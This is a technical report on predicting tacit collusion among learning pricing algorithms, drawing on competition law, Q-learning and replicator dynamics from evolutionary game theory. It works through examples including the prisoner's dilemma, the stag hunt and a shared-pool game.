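# Predicting emergent collusion among learning AI agents using evolutionary dynamics

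## Background: tacit collusion, learning agents and the replicator equation

Tacit collusion is joint behaviour that keeps prices or profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. Economists first studied it in industries where a few firms watch one another closely. Many sellers now leave pricing to learning algorithms, which repeatedly adjust a price in response to market data. Two such algorithms can end up charging high prices together although nobody planned it. Equations from evolutionary game theory, which grew out of biology and describes how competing types spread through a population, might predict this before the algorithms run.

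*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes a town where two merchants sell the same widget. If they meet in a tavern and agree to raise prices together, they break the law. Prices can also rise without an agreement if each merchant uses a pricing program that tries different prices, records the profit and shifts towards prices that have been profitable. The programs have no communication channel, and their owners asked only for profit. Fisher (2025), in the American Antitrust Institute's magazine, reports that pricing algorithms built on Q-learning (explained below) and on large language models consistently learn to charge high prices on their own. The best-known Q-learning experiments are the pricing simulations by Emilio Calvano and co-authors.

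### Why competition law usually misses it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the main US statute against price-fixing, and courts read it as requiring an agreement. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process by which a few firms in effect share monopoly power, and called it "not in itself unlawful". Matching prices are weak evidence of an agreement, since two sellers whose costs rise on the same day will both charge more. A plaintiff therefore needs additional evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

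Recent cases have tested this rule, but on easier facts than those of the two merchants. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels, without finding anyone liable. According to the complaint, the hotels fed private data on room prices and occupancy into one vendor's software and charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had earlier reached the opposite result in a case about the same vendor. Both cases involved a shared tool, whereas the merchants have separate programs and no common vendor. Gauci argues in *When Prices Align and No One Has Spoken* that a situation like theirs falls outside the law on agreements on both sides of the Atlantic.

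Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and concerted practices, but the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) notes that firms may adapt to what they expect rivals to do, provided each sets its own policy. European law could also reach tacit collusion through Article 102, which covers abuse of a dominant position. In guidelines of September 2026, the European Commission (2026) stated that several firms can hold such a position collectively through tacit coordination, without an agreement. It added that enforcement on this basis has been rare and that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. Dominance itself is lawful, so the Commission would still have to show an abuse.

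In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that courts tolerate tacit collusion among people because of two difficulties. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, and a judge can hardly order a manager to ignore a rival's public price. Sethi thinks software removes both difficulties, because a court can run the program in a simulated market, see whether it settles on rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, and order the firm to use a different program. Most scholars have presumed the opposite. Gauci would intervene earlier, by requiring firms in concentrated markets to assess a pricing system before switching it on. Both proposals would be much more practical if courts and firms could reliably predict what a learning rule will do.

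### Equilibrium, undercutting and punishment

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is not necessarily good for the players. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field.

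| A player's own payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Price competition has the same logic. In the Bertrand model, two sellers offer identical goods and buyers go to the cheaper one. Say there are 100 buyers and each unit costs 10 to make. If both sellers charge 20, they split the market and earn 500 each. A seller that cuts its price to 18 takes every buyer and earns 800, while its rival earns nothing. If the rival matches the cut, each earns 400, and each can again gain by undercutting the other. This incentive disappears only when price equals cost, which is the model's Nash equilibrium.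 (If the products differ, some buyers stay loyal and the equilibrium price is above cost.) A supra-competitive price is any price above this one-shot equilibrium, whatever the reason for it. If the sellers can charge only 20 or 18, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 20 is cooperation.

Cooperation can be the better choice when the game is repeated. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to the present one. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice whenever δ is at least 1/2 (computed here). The punishment is a return to ordinary competition, which the European Commission's guidelines accept as a possible deterrent.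 The guidelines also require that each firm can observe what the others do, because punishment depends on it. A program that keeps no record of its rival's past prices therefore cannot punish a price cut.

Equilibrium analysis shows that high prices can last, but mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. A forecaster therefore can't use equilibrium analysis alone to predict whether two programs that start out knowing nothing will reach high prices, because that depends on how they learn.

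### Q-learning

In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error without a model of the environment. It keeps a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the long-run payoff from each action in each state. A state is what the agent observes before it acts, such as last round's prices. An agent that observes nothing has a single state and one Q-value per action.

Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives payoff *r* and finds itself in state *s′*. It then changes one entry in the table:

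Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value available in the new state. Multiplying it by δ and adding *r* gives a new estimate of the action's value, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of continuing with the actions the agent currently rates highest. Subtracting the old Q-value gives the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the new estimate. Bloembergen and colleagues write γ for δ.

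For example, suppose a one-state agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and its Q-values are 20 for cooperating and 22 for defecting. If both players cooperate, the agent receives 3. The fresh estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 22 = 22.8, which exceeds the old one by 2.8, so the Q-value for cooperating rises by a tenth of that, to 20.28. If the other player defects instead, the agent receives 0, the fresh estimate is 19.8 and the Q-value for cooperating falls to 19.98. The Q-value for defecting stays at 22 in both cases because the agent updates only the Q-value of the action it took.

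An agent that always took its best-rated action might never discover that another had become better, so it has to explore. Under ε-greedy exploration it picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent above would defect 95% of the time, since half of its random picks land on defection anyway. Boltzmann exploration instead makes the probability of action *i* depend on the size of its Q-value:

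pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature. With Q-values of 20.28 for cooperating and 22 for defecting, a Boltzmann agent cooperates about 15% of the time at τ = 1 and about 46% of the time at τ = 10 (computed for this report). Its behaviour shifts gradually as the Q-values change, whereas an ε-greedy agent responds only to which Q-value is higher, so a tiny change near a tie can switch it from 95% defection to 95% cooperation.

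A single Q-learner in a stable environment is guaranteed to converge to the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate α shrinks suitably towards zero. Tuyls and Nowé (2005) point out in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this guarantee no longer holds once other agents are learning too. The payoff from an action then depends on what the others have learned, so an agent's best policy can change as they learn.

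### The replicator equation

Imagine a large population whose members meet at random and play a game. Each member belongs to a type that always plays the same strategy, and types with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Write xᵢ for the share of type *i*, fᵢ for its expected payoff and f̄ for the average payoff in the population. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A type's share xᵢ grows when the type earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The rate of change is proportional to both this gap and xᵢ, so a type that is absent stays absent.

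In the prisoner's dilemma, let *x* be the share of cooperators. Cooperators earn 3x on average and defectors earn 5x + (1 − x), so the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x). This is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so cooperation dies out from any mixed starting state (computed here). The equation has two rest points, x = 0 and x = 1, where x does not change. Only x = 0 is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. At x = 1, introducing a single defector is enough to make cooperation decline.

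The stag hunt has two stable outcomes. Two hunters who both go for stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes for stag alone gets 1, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does. If a share *x* of the population hunts stag, stag hunters get 1 + 3*x* on average, which beats 3 only when *x* exceeds 2/3. Populations that start above 2/3 end up all hunting stag, and those that start below it end up all hunting hare. Each of these ranges is a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the process leads to a given rest point. The border between them, *x* = 2/3, is an unstable rest point.

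The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure when players can punish defection. Suppose one type cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever, while the other type always defects. For δ above 1/2, both pure populations are stable, and the boundary between their basins of attraction is where the punishing type's share is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). That share is 50% at δ = 0.6 and about 6% at δ = 0.9 (computed here), so the basin leading to cooperation is much larger when players are more patient. Real learners can play many other strategies.

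### Reading one learner as a population

A pricing program chooses each action with some probability, and these probabilities, like population shares, are non-negative and add up to one. If the program learns by making an action more likely when its payoff has been above average, its probabilities should change roughly as population shares do through reproduction. Each of two such learners then has its own replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the other's current probabilities.

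Under Cross learning, a very simple rule from 1973, an agent raises the probability of the action it has just played in proportion to the payoff and scales the other probabilities down. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that this process becomes the replicator equation as the steps become infinitely small. Small steps average out noise, as a large population does in biology. A single payoff is a noisy signal, but if the probabilities barely move over a hundred rounds, their combined change reflects something close to the average payoff. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with steps a thousandth of the normal size, and the learners' paths followed the predicted curves closely.

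Q-learning resembles biological evolution less closely. A Q-learner stores estimates of payoffs, uses an exploration rule to turn them into probabilities of choosing each action, and updates only the estimate for the action it has just tried. Linking Q-learning to a replicator equation requires a separate derivation, which depends on conditions that do not always hold.

A forecast uses the payoffs and the learning rule, including its parameters and starting values, to predict where play will go, how often it will go there and how fast, before the agents run. For example, suppose two Cross learners in the prisoner's dilemma both start by cooperating 90% of the time. Their step size is 0.001, and their payoffs are divided by 5 to fit the 0-to-1 scale the rule needs. The replicator equation predicts that they end in mutual defection, with cooperation falling to 10% after about 15,000 rounds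 (computed here).

In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on where both learners start. If one starts by hunting stag 90% of the time, both end up hunting stag as long as the other starts by doing so more than about 35% of the time. If both starting probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, about 26% of pairs would end up hunting stag (computed here). For agents that never stop exploring, how often an outcome occurs is instead measured by occupation time, the fraction of time that play spends in a given state.

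The prisoner's dilemma forecast conflicts with the experiments in which Q-learning sellers kept prices high. Those sellers may be remembering and punishing price cuts, which the one-shot game leaves out. Q-learning may also not follow the replicator equation, even without memory.

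## Deciding what counts as collusion and what must be known to forecast it

Whether two sellers that charge high prices are colluding depends on the definition. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington defined collusion as the use of strategies that reward a rival for keeping to a high price and punish it for deviating. Other researchers apply the word to any price above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) describes both usages and adopts the second.

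### High prices with and without punishment

The case for Harrington's stricter test is that high prices can have different causes, which affect how long they are likely to last. Two sellers charging high prices normally have an incentive to undercut each other. If neither does because it would be punished, the high price will probably last, since even a seller that understands the market perfectly has no reason to cut. If the sellers have simply failed to learn that undercutting pays, the price could collapse as soon as one of them gets a better program. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) argue in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* that prices alone can't separate these cases, citing simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which Q-learners charged supra-competitive prices even where no collusive mechanism was feasible.

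*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes one way this failure can happen. Two Q-learning sellers start with every Q-value at zero. If they happen to try a profitable high price, its Q-value rises above zero. The Q-value for undercutting stays at zero because neither seller tries it, so both keep charging the high price. By contrast, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, report that their Q-learners sustained high prices by punishing price cuts temporarily, then gradually returning to cooperation, though other researchers dispute that reading.

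The main argument for the looser definition is that buyers pay the same high price in both cases. De Bijl, in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, a post for the Dutch competition authority, notes that tacit collusion harms buyers much as a cartel does. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the increase. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, built a two-firm model that rules out every channel for explicit or implicit collusion but still repeatedly produces collusive prices. A regulator who looked only for punishment would miss these high prices.

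Some cases are hard to classify under either definition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. If the other seller responds sensibly, prices can end up near the monopoly level even though neither strategy contains a threat. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) replies that this outcome is non-competitive but isn't collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and only one is behaving non-competitively.

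Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a test that a regulator can apply to one seller's data. For each price the seller charged, the regulator checks whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions. If none would have, the seller passes the test and is plausibly not colluding. When every seller in a market passes, prices are competitive.

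A further condition is that firms would choose the algorithm. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, say that mostly cooperative play does not amount to algorithmic collusion until someone shows that firms have an incentive to use the algorithm and are likely to do so. For this they cite, among other works, den Boer and Meylahn's *A (mathematical) definition of algorithmic collusion* (2024). Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, list specific requirements. Demand should be random, and the firms should not know the demand function in advance. The programs should not need to be synchronised at the start, and the gains should count towards what the firms are trying to maximise. The algorithm should also do well against reasonable competitive rivals. A program that always charges the monopoly price fails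 this last requirement, because it does very well against a copy of itself but loses badly to a rival that undercuts it.

The looser definition seems the better place to start for forecasting. Equations of learning predict what the agents will charge, and the forecaster can then ask what keeps the price there. Punishment cannot be the reason if the agents have no memory, so their high prices are supra-competitive but do not meet Harrington's definition.

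### Profit gain, end states and time spent

The most common measure is the normalised profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm once learning has settled down, πᴺ is the profit at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and πᴹ is the profit when both firms charge the monopoly price. Δ is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at monopoly. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, πᴺ is 0.2229 and πᴹ is 0.3375. An average profit of 0.315 therefore gives Δ = 0.0921/0.1146, or about 0.80, which is 41% more profit than at the Nash equilibrium (computed here). Calvano and colleagues report averages between 0.70 and 0.90.

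Δ can be used to compare markets of different sizes, but a high value does not show that the agents are punishing price cuts. It can even be high when they have learned nothing. Calvano's sellers chose from fifteen prices, thirteen of them above the Nash price. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that two sellers who picked from this list at random would score about 0.50. With a list of prices centred on the Nash price, random pricing scores about −0.51. A forecaster should therefore compare Δ with the score for random pricing as well as with zero.

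Δ can also mislead about whether the firms benefit, because it ignores profits earned during learning. Calvano's simulations took at least 400,000 periods to settle. At their discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. (Buyers in period 400,000 still pay the high price, so this objection matters more for predicting which algorithms firms will adopt than for measuring harm.)

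A second measure is the probability that learning ends in a collusive state. It suits agents whose exploration dies out, and it can incorporate Harrington's definition directly. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which two Q-learners remembered the previous round and could charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price. About 41% of runs ended with both sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Another 2.4% ended in grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects, and 3.6% ended with both always defecting. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet by the end, both sellers were charging the monopoly price about 75% of the time. The share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium, 43%, therefore understates how often buyers faced high prices.

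This probability also depends on how the forecaster classifies borderline states. Den Boer and colleagues count grim trigger as collusive if collusion requires only a reward-punishment scheme, since grim trigger contains a punishment. Meylahn and Schäfer classify it as uncooperative because a single random price cut ends the cooperation for good.

If agents keep exploring, there is no final state to classify. Meylahn and Schäfer think this is the more realistic case, since a deployed program has to keep adapting to changes in demand and in its rivals. They use occupation time instead, arguing that the harm depends on how long a high price lasts as well as how high it is.

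Occupation time is misleading when a simulation is too short. If agents switch between high and low prices only once in many millions of rounds, the measured share mostly reflects where they started. To avoid this, Meylahn and Schäfer ran each setting for 200 million rounds from ten sets of starting Q-values. They treated a result as settled only if the shares of time differed by less than five percentage points across all ten. How the forecaster counts rounds in which one agent cooperates and the other defects also affects how accurate a forecast appears. With two actions and ε = 0.1, even two agents that always prefer to cooperate will both do so in only about 90% of rounds (computed here).

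### What the forecaster has to know

A forecast first requires the payoffs. In a pricing problem, these depend on demand, costs and the list of prices the program may charge. That list can matter a great deal, as the random-pricing scores show.

The learning rate α and the discount factor δ have less obvious effects. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, the share of runs that ended in win-stay, lose-shift was 28% at α = 0.05, 50% at α = 0.1 and 34% at α = 0.25. A higher δ, meaning more patient agents, makes collusion easier to sustain in equilibrium but can make it harder to learn, and the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as δ approached 1. Den Boer and colleagues suggest this may be because Q-values add up future payoffs, so they become very large when δ is close to 1, and the agents stop exploring before their estimates reach those values.

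The forecaster needs to know both the exploration rule (such as ε-greedy or Boltzmann) and its schedule. Den Boer and colleagues follow Calvano in letting the exploration rate decline as ε = exp(−βt), where *t* is the number of rounds played. They found that 55% of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium at β = 10⁻⁶, where the rate takes about 700,000 rounds to halve, but only 1% did at β = 10⁻², where it halves in about 70 rounds (halving times computed here). *Learning to Charge More* covers a different outcome, getting stuck at a high price, and exploration appears to have the opposite effect there, since the paper's lower bound on the chance of getting stuck rises as exploration falls. Agents can get stuck because they explore too little, whereas learning win-stay, lose-shift requires both agents to try cooperating at the same time, often more than once.

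Starting Q-values determine what an agent tries first. An agent that starts with zeros may stay with the first action that yields a positive payoff. If the starting values are higher than any real payoff could justify, the agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries and moves on to the others until it has tried them all. Starting values can also give an agent information about payoffs that it hasn't learned from experience. Calvano's programs began with the value of each price against a rival that prices at random, and den Boer and colleagues object that a firm could compute this only if it already knew its payoffs.

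The size of an agent's Q-table depends on what the agent observes. With two actions, an agent that remembers the last round has eight Q-values instead of two, because the last round has four possible outcomes, and two such agents have 256 possible pairs of strategies. With fifteen prices and the same memory, each agent has 3,375 Q-values (computed here), and the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits.

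The forecaster also has to know whether the program updates the Q-values of actions it did not play. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't, so at ε = 0.1 an agent with two actions updates the Q-value of its less-preferred action only one-nineteenth as often as the other (computed here), and an outdated estimate can last a long time. Some programs work out what the unplayed action would have earned and update every Q-value in every round. Banchio and Mantegazza show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that agents that update all actions at the same speed learn to avoid any action that is worse whatever the other player does, while ordinary Q-learners may keep returning to it.

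A forecaster needs to know all of this for every agent, including whether they all start at the same time. Calvano's two sellers started together with identical settings. Den Boer and colleagues say that so much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement (abstract of the newer version of *Artificial Collusion*, reproduced in the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition*, 2026).

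### The shared-pool game

Banchio and Mantegazza use a small game to illustrate the effect of these inputs. Two players, Alice and Bob, have two dollars each. Each decides whether to put the money into a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Investing is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. If both invest, the pool grows from 4 to 4*g* and each gets 2*g*. If only Alice invests, the pool grows from 2 to 2*g* and each gets *g*, but Bob also keeps his two dollars.

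| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | At g = 1.8 | Normalised payoff | Normalised, g = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 + g | 3.8 | 1 (temptation) | 1 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2g | 3.6 | g/2 (reward) | 0.9 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 2 | 1 − g/2 (punishment) | 0.1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | g | 1.8 | 0 (sucker) | 0 |

Defecting always earns a player 2 − *g* more than cooperating, because investing two dollars returns *g* to the investor whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 2 + *g* instead of 2*g*, and against a defector it brings 2 instead of *g*. Since *g* is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium.

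Subtracting *g* from each payoff and dividing by 2 gives the normalised payoffs, on the 0-to-1 scale that Meylahn and Schäfer use. ("Punishment" is the traditional name for the payoff from mutual defection and doesn't imply that either player is punishing the other.) This rescaling does not affect the equilibria. It also leaves an ε-greedy learner's behaviour unchanged if its starting Q-values are rescaled to match, because only the ranking of its Q-values matters. A Boltzmann learner also needs its temperature τ halved.

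The running case is *g* = 1.8. Defecting gains a player 0.2 per round, while mutual cooperation is worth 1.6 more to each player than mutual defection. If the players can remember and punish, grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least (2 − *g*)/*g*, or about 0.11, compared with 0.5 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (computed here). Players without memory always gain slightly by defecting, and different learning rules lead to opposite forecasts for them.

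In this game, if mutual cooperation takes the place of monopoly, the normalised profit gain Δ equals the share of all moves that are cooperative, whatever the value of *g* (computed here). Its main weakness is that different patterns of play can give the same value. Δ is 0.5 if the players choose at random, take turns exploiting each other, or cooperate together half the time and defect together the other half. Occupation times distinguish these cases, since both players cooperate in 25% of rounds in the first, 0% in the second and 50% in the third.

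## Deriving the replicator equation from Q-learning

Before using the replicator equation to predict what a program will do, we have to show that the program's choice probabilities follow the equation. The derivation is a few lines long for Cross learning, but for Q-learning it requires an extra assumption that ordinary Q-learners violate.

### Cross learning

Cross's rule works directly on probabilities. Suppose an agent plays action *j* and receives a payoff *r* between 0 and 1. With step size *h*, it makes these changes:

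pⱼ ← pⱼ + h r (1 − pⱼ)

pᵢ ← pᵢ − h r pᵢ, for every other action *i*

An agent plays the shared-pool game with normalised payoffs, *g* = 1.8 and *h* = 0.01, and cooperates half the time. If both players cooperate, the agent receives 0.9 and its probability of cooperating rises to 50.45%. If it defects against a cooperator, it receives 1 and that probability falls to 49.5%. Even a poor payoff makes an action slightly more likely, so the agent favours better actions only on average over many rounds.

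To find that average, write uᵢ for the mean payoff from action *i* against the other player's current probabilities. With probability pᵢ the agent plays *i*, whose probability then rises by h uᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. With probability pⱼ it plays some other action *j*, and pᵢ falls by h uⱼ pᵢ. Adding up the cases gives

E[Δpᵢ] = h pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. Apart from the factor *h*, the right-hand side is the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process itself, and not just its expected change, converges to this equation as *h* shrinks and the number of rounds grows to match.

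In the shared-pool game, cooperating earns 0.1 less than defecting on the normalised scale, whatever the other player does. Each player's probability of cooperating, *p*, therefore follows dp/dt = −0.1 p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the other player's strategy. At a step size of 0.001, *p* falls from 90% to 10% in about 44,000 rounds (computed here).

The theorem covers any finite stretch of time but not the infinite long run. *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023) also stresses this limitation. The replicator equation can also be badly wrong when steps are large. With *h* = 1, Cross's original rule, one round of mutual cooperation raises a player's probability of cooperating from 50% to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.5%. About 22% of pairs that start at 50% would cooperate in every round forever (computed here), although the replicator equation predicts that cooperation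 dies out. At *h* = 0.01, the chance of this is negligible.

### The Boltzmann Q-learning equation

Karl Tuyls and co-authors derived an equation for Boltzmann Q-learning in 2003. The steps below follow *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011), with the discount factor δ added back.

Take an agent with no memory, and assume that it samples all its actions while its probabilities barely change, averages the payoffs from each action and then updates every Q-value. As the intervals between updates shrink, this becomes

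dQᵢ/dt = α [uᵢ + δ max Q − Qᵢ]

Differentiating the Boltzmann rule shows that an action becomes more likely when its Q-value is rising faster than the average:

dpᵢ/dt = (pᵢ/τ) (dQᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dQⱼ/dt)

Now put the equation for the Q-values into the equation for the probabilities. The term δ max Q is the same for every action, so it cancels. The Boltzmann rule also implies that Qᵢ equals τ ln pᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and that constant cancels too. What remains contains only probabilities and payoffs:

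dpᵢ/dt = (α/τ) pᵢ (uᵢ − ū) − α pᵢ (ln pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

The part with payoffs is the replicator equation multiplied by α/τ. Bloembergen and colleagues call it selection, or exploitation. The part with logarithms is exploration, which favours actions more strongly the rarer they are. With two actions and α = 0.01, exploration alone raises an action's probability from 1% to about 1.05% in one round (computed here). Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) show in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* that this term on its own always increases entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. They compare it to mutation because it keeps bringing back actions that selection removes.

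The exploration term comes from the −Qᵢ in the update, which makes agents gradually forget old payoffs. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) show this with agents that add up past payoffs and forget them at a set rate. If the agents forget nothing, the exploration term vanishes and they follow the plain replicator equation. Mistakes can have a similar effect in other learning rules. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) add mistakes to three such rules, including one in which players learn from each other, and obtain replicator equations with a mutation term.

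### The forecast for the shared-pool game

At a rest point where every action has positive probability, selection and exploration balance. This requires uᵢ − τ ln pᵢ to be the same for every action, which gives the logit condition:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This is the Boltzmann rule with true average payoffs in place of Q-values. Economists call such a state a quantal response equilibrium. Each player responds to how the other plays, but makes errors, and errors that lose more payoff are rarer. As τ approaches zero, the players stop making errors and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. As τ grows, they choose more randomly.

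In the shared-pool game, defecting always earns 2 − *g* more than cooperating, so the probability of cooperating at the rest point is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((2 − g)/τ))

The table gives the forecast at *g* = 1.8, with payoffs in dollars (computed here).

| Temperature τ | Each player cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
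| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

There is one rest point, and defection is the likelier action at every temperature. The normalised profit gain Δ in this game equals the share of cooperative moves, so it is 0.45 at τ = 1. That might look like substantial collusion, but random play scores 0.5, and these agents are simply making a lot of errors. (Under ε-greedy exploration the forecast for the same game can be the opposite, with cooperation most of the time.)

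The equation also predicts quick convergence. The log-odds of cooperating, ln(p/(1 − p)), move towards −(2 − *g*)/τ at a rate α. An agent with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.01 that initially cooperates 90% of the time would drop below 50% after about 74 rounds (computed here).

### When the number of rest points changes

Kianercy and Galstyan studied all games with two players and two actions, and concluded that the equation always settles at a rest point at any positive temperature. When the state of play is plotted using the two players' log-odds as coordinates, any patch of starting states shrinks steadily in area as the players learn. Play therefore cannot go round in a closed loop, because paths cannot cross and the patch inside the loop would have to keep its area. Kianercy and Galstyan suggest that the cycles described in an earlier report were in fact slow convergence. Yang and colleagues later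 published a formal proof of convergence.

Where play settles can depend on temperature. At low temperatures, the stag hunt has three rest points: one near each pure equilibrium and an unstable one between them. As τ rises, the stag-hunting rest point and the unstable one meet and vanish. With the payoffs used earlier (4 for a joint stag, 1 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hare), this happens at τ ≈ 0.32 (computed here). Above that temperature, both players end up mostly hunting hare wherever they start. Kianercy and Galstyan found that the rest point that remains is usually the one near the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose action earns more against an opponent choosing at random.

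Lowering the temperature again does not return the players to their original equilibrium. Yang and colleagues call this hysteresis and propose using it by temporarily raising exploration to move players permanently from a bad equilibrium to a good one. The same method could also promote collusion. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with only two types, one that punishes defection forever and one that always defects, the punishing type is risk-dominant once δ exceeds 0.6 (computed here). A temporary increase in exploration would then tend to move two patient sellers towards cooperation.

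Unequal temperatures can create rest points that match no Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice always earns more from action A than from B, by 1 if Bob plays B and by 11 if Bob plays A. Bob prefers A only if Alice plays it more than 80% of the time. The single Nash equilibrium is for both to play A. Now suppose Bob almost never explores and Alice has a temperature of 2. If Bob plays B, Alice plays A only 62% of the time, so Bob keeps playing B. If he plays A, she plays it 99.6% of the time, so he keeps playing A. Both outcomes exist and are stable whenever Alice's temperature is between about 0.7 and 7.9 (computed here from Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas).

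A forecaster who only listed the equilibria would miss Bob's B outcome. The shared-pool game has no outcomes that this forecaster would miss, because each player's rest point depends only on that player's temperature.

### Ordinary Q-learners update one action at a time

The derivation assumed that the agent updates every Q-value in each interval, whereas an ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it has just played. At the rest point for τ = 0.1 in the shared-pool game, it would update its estimate for defecting about seven times as often as its estimate for cooperating (computed here). Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, note that several papers use the 2003 equation without mentioning the discrepancy. They correct it by multiplying each expected update by the probability of playing that action:

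E[ΔQᵢ] = α pᵢ [uᵢ + δ max Q − Qᵢ]

The rest points stay the same because the bracket must still equal zero, but the path towards them can change completely. The term δ max Q no longer cancels, because it is now multiplied by a different probability for each action. The dynamics therefore depend on the discount factor and the starting Q-values, and no equation in the probabilities alone can describe them.

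Goll and colleagues tested this on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, using α = 0.01, τ = 1 and δ = 0.8. The 2003 equation predicts that both agents settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred rounds. In one run, the agents started at 90% and 70% cooperation and cooperated almost all the time for about two million rounds before cooperation collapsed, so the first million rounds alone would have looked like stable collusion. The agents had no memory, so neither could have been punishing the other. While both cooperate, the Q-value for cooperating climbs towards 15. Once it is 10 above the Q-value for defecting, an agent defects about once in 22,000 rounds, and each defection closes the gap by only about 0.1 (computed here).

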